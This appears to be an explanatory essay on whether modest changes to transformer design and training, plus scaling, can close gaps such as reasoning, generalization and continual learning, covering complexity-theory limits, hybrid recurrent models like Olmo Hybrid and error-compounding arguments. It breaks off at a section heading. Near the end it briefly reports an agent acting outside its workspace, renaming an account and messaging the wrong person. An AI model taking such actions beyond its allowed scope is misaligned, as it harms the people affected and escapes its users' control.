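# Whether incremental architectural improvements and scaling can close the gaps critics identify in current AI

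## The gaps critics name and the claim that small changes can close them

Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write software and solve open problems in mathematics, but several prominent researchers argue that LLMs lack abilities every person has, such as getting better at a job by doing it. These researchers think LLMs can't gain such abilities with their present design, so progress requires a breakthrough. Other researchers reply that critics said much the same about abilities the models have since gained. They say the models may gain the remaining abilities the same way, through modest changes to their design and training and more computing power (compute).

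### How a transformer language model works

Nearly all of these systems are transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A separate program cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually dozens.

Each layer begins with attention, the operation that lets one position in the text draw on earlier positions. From every vector the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at each position j up to i, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

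a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m) / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all positions m up to i. The layer then adds up the values v(j), each multiplied by its weight a(i, j). In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", this lets the vector for "it" take in information from "trophy". A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again. Because the number of layers is fixed, the network can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before producing each token.

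The layers' computations depend on numbers called weights, or parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of them, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview of the dispute in the news outlet Transformer. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. Its error on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. An algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to lower this error. The result is called a base model.

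Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights on narrower material. Developers supply examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. At first the rewards came mostly from human ratings. Increasingly they come from automatic checks that accept or reject the model's answers to coding or mathematics tasks, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that within about a year these later stages have started to match and overtake general pretraining in the compute they use.

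After training, developers freeze the weights and release the model. Anything a user teaches it afterwards stays in its context, the text the network is currently processing, and is lost when the session ends unless the surrounding software (the harness) saves notes and feeds them back in. The current paradigm consists of large neural networks, mostly transformers, that developers pretrain to predict data, fine-tune partly by reinforcement learning, and deploy with fixed weights.

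### The gaps and the people who press them

A gap, in this dispute, is an ability that critics say current systems lack and that humans have. Six come up again and again:

- Reasoning means chaining inferences reliably, including on problems longer or stranger than those in training.
- Planning means choosing a series of actions by working out where each would lead.
- Generalization means carrying what one has learned into unfamiliar cases. Compositional generalization is the special case of new combinations of familiar parts.
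- Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skill from new experience without losing old abilities. Networks that train on new material often do lose them, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.
- Data efficiency means learning from few examples.
- Understanding the physical world means knowing how objects behave and what an action would do to them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, criticizes current AI for its weaknesses in reasoning, planning and generalization. He proposes neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, code or logic. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he supports this proposal with results from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Apple researchers found in 2025 that language models could handle small stacks but failed on larger ones, whereas a conventional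 algorithm works for any number of discs. Marcus also cites a Tufts University experiment on a robotics version of the puzzle. A neural network joined to a symbolic planner solved the three-block task 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural robot controller. It also solved an unseen four-block version 78% of the time, while the neural controllers never did. The comparison somewhat favours the hybrid because its designers built it for this kind of task. Marcus acknowledges this and says he wants a general system that works out the right structure for each occasion, which nobody has yet. Belle and Marcus (2026), in their scholarly paper *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, claim only that the approach is the most promising path. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) makes a related proposal from cognitive science, in which language works alongside probabilistic programs,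 which are explicit models of a situation that can calculate with uncertainty.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, thinks current AI lacks a world model. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined this as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. Such a system can plan by simulating sequences of actions and choosing one it predicts will end well. LeCun thinks that today's agents mostly act without predicting the results, and that training on text will not give them this ability. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), learns from images, video and other noisy data by predicting a compressed version of the data instead of every pixel or word.

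François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, objects to the usual measure of success. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives his 2019 definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". By this definition, a system with many skills may have little intelligence if it needed large amounts of data to learn each one. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) argued that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization" and called for tests of how efficiently a system explores an unfamiliar environment and infers its rules. He favours using neural networks to guide a search over small programs.

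The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made continual learning the best-known complaint of 2025. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. No one would learn to play this way, but notes are all a user can give a model with frozen weights. He saw "no obvious way" to fit continuous learning into LLMs. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel wrote that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. He now expects AI systems that do AI research to close the gap.

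Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, considers poor generalization the most fundamental problem. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, while another does nearly as well after 100 and will have the better career. Sutskever grants that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors practised for millions of years. But mathematics and coding are too recent for that, so he infers that people have a better learning algorithm. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the better algorithm would replace the transformer or just train it differently, and Sutskever declines to describe the principle he has in mind.

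### Where a small change ends and a new paradigm begins

Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current approach will not reach human-level AI as it stands, and they sort the possible additions into "evolutions" and "paradigm shifts". Evolutions are topics that a large, active research community already studies in the biggest models, such as continual learning, working memory, near-unlimited context and robust decision-making in interactive environments. Paradigm shifts are more dramatic changes, "such as completely novel architectures or optimization procedures", and are harder to predict.

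This criterion is awkward because it classifies an idea partly by how many people work on it, so a paradigm shift can become an evolution once the large laboratories take it up. A defender of incremental progress who adopted it could hardly be proved wrong, because anything that closes a gap will have attracted many researchers by then. World models already fall into both categories. Genewein and colleagues list explicit representations of them as a possible shift, but also discuss integrating internal world models as part of the current paradigm's evolution.

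It seems better to keep their distinction and judge each change by how much of the existing system it keeps. An incremental change modifies the architecture, training or inference but keeps most of the current paradigm. A paradigm shift replaces the core architecture, the objective or the learning procedure. LeCun's programme counts as a shift because JEPA gives up predicting raw data. So does the programme of David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, who according to Transformer wants to train systems by reinforcement learning with no human data. Marcus's hybrids could be either. An LLM that calls a planning program is an incremental change, while a symbolic planner that uses a neural network only to recognise objects is a paradigm shift.

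In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander suggests treating the difference between today's LLMs and a future human-level system as one of degree. He pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree and asks how far back the two share a common ancestor. For LeCun, that ancestor could be deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, with the transformer as a later mistake. Marcus expects the future system to combine insights from deep learning with something else.

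Even with a clear definition, people disagree about actual cases. The most important is chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Each extra token sends the growing text through the network again, so a model that writes out its working can perform many more steps in sequence than one that answers at once. From 2024 on, developers used reinforcement learning to make models good at this. The network remained a transformer that emits one token at a time, which is why many people file the change under training. Some critics rate it lower still. In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun called chain of thought a "very, very inefficient way" of pushing such systems towards reasoning. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that training on reasoning traces only reshapes a store of patterns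 and leaves the kind of system unchanged. (Chang's own remedy, a layer of software above the model that verifies, remembers and decides when to stop, keeps the LLM and so looks incremental itself.)

Alexander puts chain of thought on the same short list of landmarks as the transformer and deep learning. Chollet also treated the results as a real break. When a system of this type passed his first ARC benchmark, he wrote that passing it demonstrates "non-zero fluid intelligence", something beyond memorized skill (quoted in Willison 2025). The training objective also changed from predicting text to earning reward, and if most of the compute now goes to the later stages of training, "fine-tuning" is becoming a poor name for them. Sutskever told Patel that with a whole new way of training, the line between scaling and using one's resources differently becomes "a little bit ambiguous". On balance,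 chain-of-thought training is still an incremental change, though about as large as one can be, because it kept the architecture and pretraining intact and added reinforcement learning on top.

Fast-updating memory layers raise the opposite difficulty. A small set of weights in such a layer keeps changing while the model processes text, for instance through a brief gradient step after each block of tokens, so the weights store some information about recent text. The engineering change is modest, because developers can insert these layers into an otherwise ordinary network and pretrain it on next-token prediction as before. But frozen weights are part of what defines the current paradigm, and a model with these layers keeps learning during use. It could therefore be classed as a small modification of current models based on its components, or as a new kind of system based on its behaviour.

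A critic can be pessimistic about LLMs in general and still think a specific gap can be closed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, puts LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence. But he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from an altered version of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight.

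### The argument and where it can fail

The case for incremental progress is an argument from precedent:

1. Critics described earlier gaps, multi-step reasoning among them, as fundamental limits of the approach.
2. Modest changes to architecture and training, combined with more compute, closed those gaps.
3. The remaining gaps are of the same kind as the ones that closed.
4. Therefore modest changes and more compute may close the remaining gaps too.

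A single gap closed by small changes is enough to refute the claim that such changes never close gaps, but showing that the remaining gaps will probably close requires a much longer and less selective record. Patel reasoned from a precedent of this sort in December 2025. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, was incomplete in GPT-3 and has improved ever since. He expected continual learning to follow a similar course, reaching human level in perhaps five to ten years.

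Critics can deny that the earlier gaps really closed. The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems, including hierarchical planning, generalization and reliability, on which it says LLMs have made no progress at all. That claim is hard to reconcile with what the models now do, and the list omits multi-step reasoning in mathematics and code, the defenders' best example. Sutskever's example of the student raises a more serious worry, that a model drilled on thousands of similar problems may score higher on a test without improving in the underlying ability. Patel, though critical of how models learn, concluded in his 2025 essay that the models of mid-2025 were actually reasoning, after reading what they wrote before answering.

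Critics can also accept that a gap closed but deny that the change was incremental. Moore's law looks like a smooth curve but rested on many separate technical breakthroughs, as Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, pointed out in a discussion that the journalist 张 summarised in Chinese in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"). A steady trend in AI could likewise be the result of several inventions that nobody could have planned. Marcus argues similarly in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), where he says that companies have quietly put symbolic methods into products such as Claude Code. But critics cannot dismiss a change such as chain of thought as a mere workaround and also call it a paradigm shift, because a paradigm shift must have achieved something.

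The remaining gaps may differ in kind from those already closed, and this is probably the argument's weakest point. Reasoning in mathematics and code had two advantages: people had written down a vast number of worked examples, and a program can check the answers. Learning one editor's taste over six months has neither advantage. Physical skill is also short of data. Transformer reports that useful first-person video is so scarce that start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. Continual learning also conflicts with keeping a model's weights frozen after training. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) argues on philosophical grounds that the requirements of general intelligence sit at separate levels (computational, evolutionary, legal and economic), so no single architectural advance could meet them all. Even if that is right, many small advances might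 still be enough.

No one type of evidence can test all of these premises. A formal proof can show that a certain network cannot compute something, but the result covers only the idealised network in the theorem, and a small addition may remove the limitation. Experiments that alter one component of a small model can isolate a cause, though the effect may not persist at full size. Histories of progress can estimate how much came from minor changes and how much from compute, but the answer depends on what the historian counts as minor. The critics' own benchmarks are the fairest check on whether a gap has closed, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years and that test material leaks into training data. Deployed systems show what works in practice, but their results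 don't separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Experts can assess what nobody has yet tried, but Sarma and colleagues also point out that the field has no track record of resolved forecasts against which to calibrate their predictions.

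## What transformers cannot compute in one pass, and what small changes add

Some criticism of transformers rests on mathematical proofs of a limit on what they can work out before producing a token. The proofs concern reasoning in a narrow sense, namely how many steps a network can carry out when each step needs the result of the one before. Letting the model write intermediate text removes this limit in theory, and a small change to some of its layers removes part of it.

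### A fixed number of rounds

A longer prompt gives each layer of a transformer more positions to process, but it doesn't add layers. A chip can process all those positions at once, which is why transformers train so quickly.

Theorists describe such a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each read some bits and output one. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates between input and output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of this work, compares transformers with a class of problems called TC0. A problem belongs to TC0 if circuits can solve it without exceeding some fixed depth, however long the input gets. The circuits may use NOT, AND and OR gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate may have any number of inputs, but the number of gates can grow no faster than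 some fixed power of the input length. TC0 therefore contains the problems that many such gates, working in parallel, can solve in a fixed number of steps.

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. To prove this, theorists build a small circuit for each operation in a layer and join the circuits. Attention averages over all n positions, which requires majority gates. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the whole circuit. The proof assumes that the network stores each number with about log n bits, roughly what it takes to record a position in the text. With a constant number of bits, the network can solve only a smaller class of problems, which doesn't include computing a majority vote.

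A shell game is the standard example of a problem believed to lie outside TC0. Five cups stand in a row, someone repeatedly swaps two of them, and the task is to give the final order. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming version in which each line of code swaps the values of two variables and the model has to predict the final value of one. Both tasks require state tracking, which means keeping a record of a situation through a sequence of updates. Counting how many times each swap occurs is not enough, because the same swaps in a different sequence can leave the cups in a different order.

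Combining swaps in pairs is faster. Sixty-four swaps become 32 rearrangements, then 16, and after six rounds only one remains. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, and circuits of that depth, with two inputs per gate, define a class called NC1. Barrington showed in 1986 that every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a series of swaps of five objects. So if constant-depth circuits could track the cups through any number of swaps, they could solve everything in NC1, which most theorists believe is impossible.

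The limit may be mild at ordinary lengths, since the theorem rules out only a single network that works at every length. With the pairing trick, each extra round doubles the number of swaps a network can handle. If a round takes a few layers, a network with several dozen layers can handle thousands of swaps.

### What writing steps down adds

A model that writes down the order of the cups after every swap avoids the problem, since it needs only enough depth to apply one swap to the order it last wrote. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so each order could be written as a single token.

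In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what such intermediate text adds in general. They studied which yes-or-no problems a transformer with the best possible weights can solve if it writes t(n) tokens before answering a question of length n. The set of solvable problems depends heavily on how t(n) grows.

Letting a transformer write out a logarithmic number of intermediate steps, around ten for an input of a thousand tokens, adds little or nothing to what it can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that these transformers stay within L, the class of problems solvable with working memory that grows only logarithmically with the input, and they found no concrete problem where so few steps help. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter bound from later work, which puts such transformers back inside TC0. If the conjecture about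 TC0 is right, so few steps therefore don't enable a model to track the object through a long shell game.

A linear number of steps, meaning one proportional to the input length n, is enough for a transformer to simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. The shell game is an automaton with 120 states. These transformers are still limited to problems that an ordinary algorithm could solve in roughly n² time, which the survey also confirms.

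With a polynomial number of steps (n², n³ or any other fixed power), transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. P includes solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets, which takes at most about n² steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta state the same equivalence.

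In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The difficulty is finding the symbol now under the machine's head, since the transformer has no tape. It adds up the past moves to get the head's current position, uses attention to find the last step at which the head was in that position, and reads off the symbol written at that step.

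This construction assumes an idealised transformer with slightly altered normalization and attention that divides all the weight equally among the best-matching positions. Real attention gives every position some weight. These idealisations probably don't matter much, since the survey cites a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if they can write unlimited tokens. The amount of computation is a more serious obstacle. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, n² is 100 million, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves expect that running a large model for polynomially many steps would usually be impractical.

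### A minus sign in the recurrent layer

The alternative to writing the state down is to give the network somewhere to keep it. A recurrent layer reads the text in order and maintains a state, a block of numbers of fixed size that it updates at every token. Older recurrent networks passed the state through a nonlinear function each time. They were good at state tracking but slow to train, because the hardware had to process the tokens one after another. Newer layers such as Mamba and DeltaNet use a linear update:

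h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + b(t)

The matrix A(t) and the vector b(t) depend on the current token but not on the state. Two of these updates in a row are equivalent to one update of the same form, so a chip can combine them in pairs, as with the swaps, and process a whole text in parallel.

What such a layer can track depends on the eigenvalues of A(t), the factors by which the matrix multiplies the state along particular directions. Designers had kept them between 0 and 1, so that old information either stays or fades. That range is poorly suited to parity, the simplest state-tracking task, which is to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

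Parity is easy to compute if the state can be multiplied by a negative factor. Let the state be a single number h, starting at 1. On each 1, set h = −h, and on each 0, leave h unchanged. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the state becomes −1, −1, 1, −1. A negative final state means the string has an odd number of 1s, in this case three. The rule works for strings of any length, and the state takes only two values.

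Suppose instead that the factor has to lie between 0 and 1, say 0.5. On a run of 1s the state goes 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, shrinking towards zero from the same side. After enough 1s, rounding makes the states for odd and even counts identical. Adding a constant at each step only changes the value the state approaches. With a factor of exactly 1, the layer can count the 1s, but the count eventually outgrows any fixed number of bits.

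Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that at fixed numerical precision, a linear recurrent network can solve parity at every length only if some transition matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue. This holds even if the network stacks more layers or mixes the components of the state. They fixed this by widening the eigenvalue range to [−1, 1], which adds no computation. In Mamba, each factor s becomes 2s − 1. In DeltaNet, the matrix I − βkkᵀ becomes I − 2βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length one and β lies between 0 and 1.

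The same factor of 2 lets DeltaNet track the swaps in the shell game. With β = 1 and k = (1, −1)/√2, the new matrix turns a state (x, y) into (y, x), while the old one replaces both values with their average, (x + y)/2, which destroys the information about which value was where.

Grazzi and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 256, scoring them from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). On parity, the wider range raised Mamba's score from 0.000 to 1.000 and DeltaNet's from 0.017 to 1.000, while a transformer scored 0.022. DeltaNet also learned to follow swaps of five objects with a single layer. But when each input could rearrange the five objects in any way, every model's accuracy on whole sequences fell to zero before length 30. One DeltaNet transition can perform only one swap, and such a rearrangement may need four. Spreading each rearrangement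 over four tokens let a five-layer DeltaNet follow about 50 rearrangements.

Researchers keep finding extensions of this kind that add little computation. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a relative of DeltaNet with a separate decay factor for each component of the state. Letting those factors go negative as well gives two reflections in one update, which together make a rotation. A single layer can then count in cycles of any length or track arbitrary rearrangements of four objects, at 96–97% of the original speed.

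### Combining recurrence with attention

Recurrent layers have the opposite weakness to attention. Their state has a fixed size and can't hold an arbitrarily long text, so a recurrent network does poorly at copying a passage or looking up one entry in a long list. Attention avoids this by keeping a key and a value for every earlier token, but that takes much more memory in long contexts. In one comparison by Merrill and colleagues, a full attention layer stores 512 MiB at a context of 32,000 tokens, while a layer of Gated DeltaNet (DeltaNet with an added decay factor) stores about 1 MiB at any length.

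A hybrid model mixes attention layers with recurrent layers, and several laboratories already release such models. Merrill and colleagues proved that hybrids can compute things that neither kind of layer can alone. Their example is a program that stores a long list of bits, repeatedly swaps five variables and then uses one of them to look up a bit. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer can't follow the swaps at every length, and a purely recurrent network can't hold the list. In a hybrid, the recurrent layers can follow the swaps and attention can fetch the bit. Hybrids can solve every problem in NC1 if blank filler tokens are added to the input.

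Results from small trained networks matched the theory. A transformer became less accurate as the number of swaps grew, a recurrent network failed on long lists, and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect on the combined task. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid scored 57% on that task at 128 swaps, where guessing gives about 50%. The training programs for the tasks with swaps included checks that revealed the variables' values partway through, so the networks had more information than ordinary code would give them.

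### Olmo Hybrid

Results on toy programs don't show whether the change is worth making in a real language model, so Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, built a hybrid counterpart to an existing transformer, Olmo 3 7B. In three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers, attention reaches back only over a limited window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, so that three recurrent layers alternate with one full attention layer. It has 7.0 billion parameters to Olmo 3's 6.8 billion, and they pretrained it on about 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same settings as Olmo 3.

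The hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. It matched Olmo 3's prediction error on web text with 35% fewer. The scores of the finished base models are closer together than those savings might suggest:

| Test | Olmo 3, after pretraining | Hybrid, after pretraining | Olmo 3, final base model | Hybrid, final base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
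| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Science multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Other multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| MMLU Pro (held out) | 31.2 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 41.7 |
| LBPP, coding (held out) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.7 | 16.8 |

Olmo 3's developers had not used the held-out tests while designing it. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for Olmo 3. Part of that gain comes from a different way of handling token positions. With the same method as Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9, and at 4,000 tokens it was slightly behind Olmo 3.

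A hybrid counts as an incremental change because it keeps the stack of layers, the next-token objective and almost all of the training recipe, although Merrill and colleagues call it "a fundamentally different architecture". It saves between a third and a half of the training data, which is a lot for an incremental change.

To check that the savings weren't peculiar to one run, they also trained small models, from 60 million to about a billion parameters, on identical data. They then fitted a standard formula for the prediction error L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

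L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

With α and β both fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the uncertainty intervals didn't overlap. That difference is only 12%, but because the exponent is small, it implies a large difference in training tokens. If E and A were equal, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to reach the same error ((94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22)). When the exponents can vary, the intervals for the separate coefficients mostly overlap, so the fit is less decisive. The projected token saving grows from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion, but nobody in this study trained a hybrid that large.

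Merrill and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why following swaps might help a model answer exam questions. They suggest that predicting text consists of a huge number of small tasks, a few common and most rare, and that a model learns each one after seeing enough examples. If an architecture can't express a task exactly, the model can still approximate it with a kind of lookup table, but it needs more examples to fill the table. A more expressive architecture would therefore learn more tasks from the same data, which would lower B without changing the exponents. The measurements fit this prediction.

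It does not fit one of their own control experiments. Gated DeltaNet hybrids scaled almost exactly as well without negative eigenvalues as with them, although the toy programs had shown that state tracking depends on the negative values. Similarly, Siems and colleagues found that at 1.3 billion parameters their more expressive layer only matched ordinary KDA at language modelling. Olmo Hybrid was also behind on code after pretraining, even though code is where state tracking ought to matter most.

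Some evidence points the other way. Hybrids built with Mamba-2, whose expressive power stays within TC0, performed worse than the transformer at the largest size in the small-model study. Nobody has settled whether Gated DeltaNet already exceeds TC0 without negative eigenvalues. Merrill and colleagues accept that another property, such as more stable training, may contribute. The theory seems to have led them to a better architecture but not to fully explain why it is better.

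### From what a network can express to what it does

These theorems concern expressive power, meaning what a model can compute with some setting of its weights. Gradient descent may never find that setting. Parity illustrates this. It lies inside TC0 because majority gates can count the 1s, so the TC0 bound can't explain why the transformer in the experiment by Grazzi and colleagues did little better than guessing.

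*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) analyses a related problem in linear recurrent layers. Suppose a small error has pushed the parity state from 1 to 1.01. Two 1s in the input take it to −1.01 and back to 1.01, and further flips never shrink the error. Chung and colleagues proved that any linear update that preserves every state exactly also preserves any error in the directions that separate the states. A trained network's weights are never quite exact, so new errors keep adding up. A nonlinear update can pull the state back towards 1 or −1 each time.

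Networks trained on sequences of up to 60 steps were tested on longer ones to find how far each could go with at least 90% accuracy. Gated DeltaNet tracked parity for 1,000 steps, the longest length tested. On following rearrangements of three objects, it failed to learn the task with one layer and lasted only 200 steps with two. Two nonlinear recurrent networks reached 1,000 steps on every task. One linear design also reached 1,000 on three objects, so linear designs don't inevitably fail at these lengths, but a proof that an architecture can track a state gives little indication of how long a trained model will do so. The nonlinear networks give up the parallel training that made transformers practical at scale.

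The negative results also depend on unproved conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that no one has disproved even TC0 = P. So a transformer with enough blank filler tokens might solve every problem in P without writing any steps. AI systems have recently settled several neighbouring questions. In November 2026 an Anthropic model proved that VP ≠ VNP, which means that computing a matrix function called the permanent takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ranks it as the year's most important result in the field so far. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day (Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). But the theorem concerns arithmetic on polynomials and doesn't separate TC0 from NC1.

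Widely held conjectures can also be false. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that models at both companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. But Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables. If TC0 equals NC1, the circuits used to prove it might be just as useless for building a network.

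Even if the conjectures hold, a bound on one pass doesn't limit what a transformer can compute by writing text and rereading it. The TC0 result therefore doesn't show that language models can't carry out long chains of reasoning, because they can use the text they produce along the way, and developers now train them to do so. The bound does imply that a transformer may have to write something like a thousand intermediate results to follow a thousand swaps reliably, whereas a recurrent layer with the right eigenvalues could keep track as it reads. The theorems also take the weights as given, so they have no direct bearing on whether a model can learn from few examples or go on learning after its release.

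## Arguments that errors must accumulate and that false answers cannot be eliminated

Writing out intermediate steps helps a transformer only if it gets the steps right. LeCun argues that it will make mistakes if the answer is long enough, and that training can't fix this. A separate group of proofs seems to show that language models will always state some falsehoods. If either argument held in the form its strongest advocates give it, no incremental change could make these models reliable.

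### LeCun's formula

The argument is about autoregressive models, meaning those that write one token at a time. Suppose every token has the same probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. Suppose also that these errors are independent and that no later token can undo them. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 1%, the model's chance of success falls to 50% at about 69 steps and to about 37% at 100 steps. With e = 0.1%, it falls to 50% at about 693 steps, which is ten times as many. But for any e above zero, the chance of success still approaches zero as n grows.

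The Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err") reproduces LeCun's 2023 posts on this. In them, he grants that training can lower e but argues that it "simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called independence "a very strong assumption". Yet according to the marketing news site PPC Land, his slides still included the formula in September 2025, with the comment "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

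Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable. That is the right question, because the formula applies to any process whose steps must all go right, not just to language models. A robot following a plan from a world model is another example. Computers and communication networks also lose and flip bits constantly, and engineers made them dependable by adding error correction.

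### Errors that don't matter and errors that can be undone

The formula treats every token as equally important. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite measurements suggesting that only about 5–10% of tokens depend heavily on distant context. They propose separate error rates for these k key tokens and for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

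A 1,000-token answer with a 1% error rate at each token has a 0.004% chance of being entirely correct. If only 90 of those tokens matter, the chance that all 90 are correct is 40%. But if these key tokens remain 9% of the text as answers get longer, the chance still declines exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly. The decline stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues expect that it does, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and the error rates for key and other tokens together on one benchmark.

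The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, though dropping it doesn't always make the model's expected reliability higher. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that generating text token by token lowers reliability at a rate that depends on how strongly the tokens are correlated. Majumdar also argues that no model can exceed a certain reliability, because the context leaves some of the output uncertain. More context can reduce part of that uncertainty, and the rest comes from ambiguity in the task.

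If the model or its harness catches and repairs 90% of errors, an error rate of 1% has the effect of 0.1%, and the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to 50% rises from 69 to 693. Repairing 99% of errors raises it to about 6,900. LeCun is right that the system will always fail at some length, but repair can push that length beyond that of any task people want done.

Harnesses can already do some of this. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching checkpoints of an agent's context and working environment. After a failure, the agent can return to an earlier state with information from the failed attempt, which raised success rates across several models and harnesses. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) uses a controller that detects when a chain of reasoning has gone wrong and resets it. On a set of hard mathematics problems that take about 28 steps, the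 success rate was 42.7% with the controller and 21.3% with a search over many reasoning paths. The controller's repairs succeeded 71.2% of the time.

Some mistakes can't be undone, however. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which the agent changed something outside its workspace only twice, when it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't unsend a message. Repairs also take time, and repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

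### Tests of long execution

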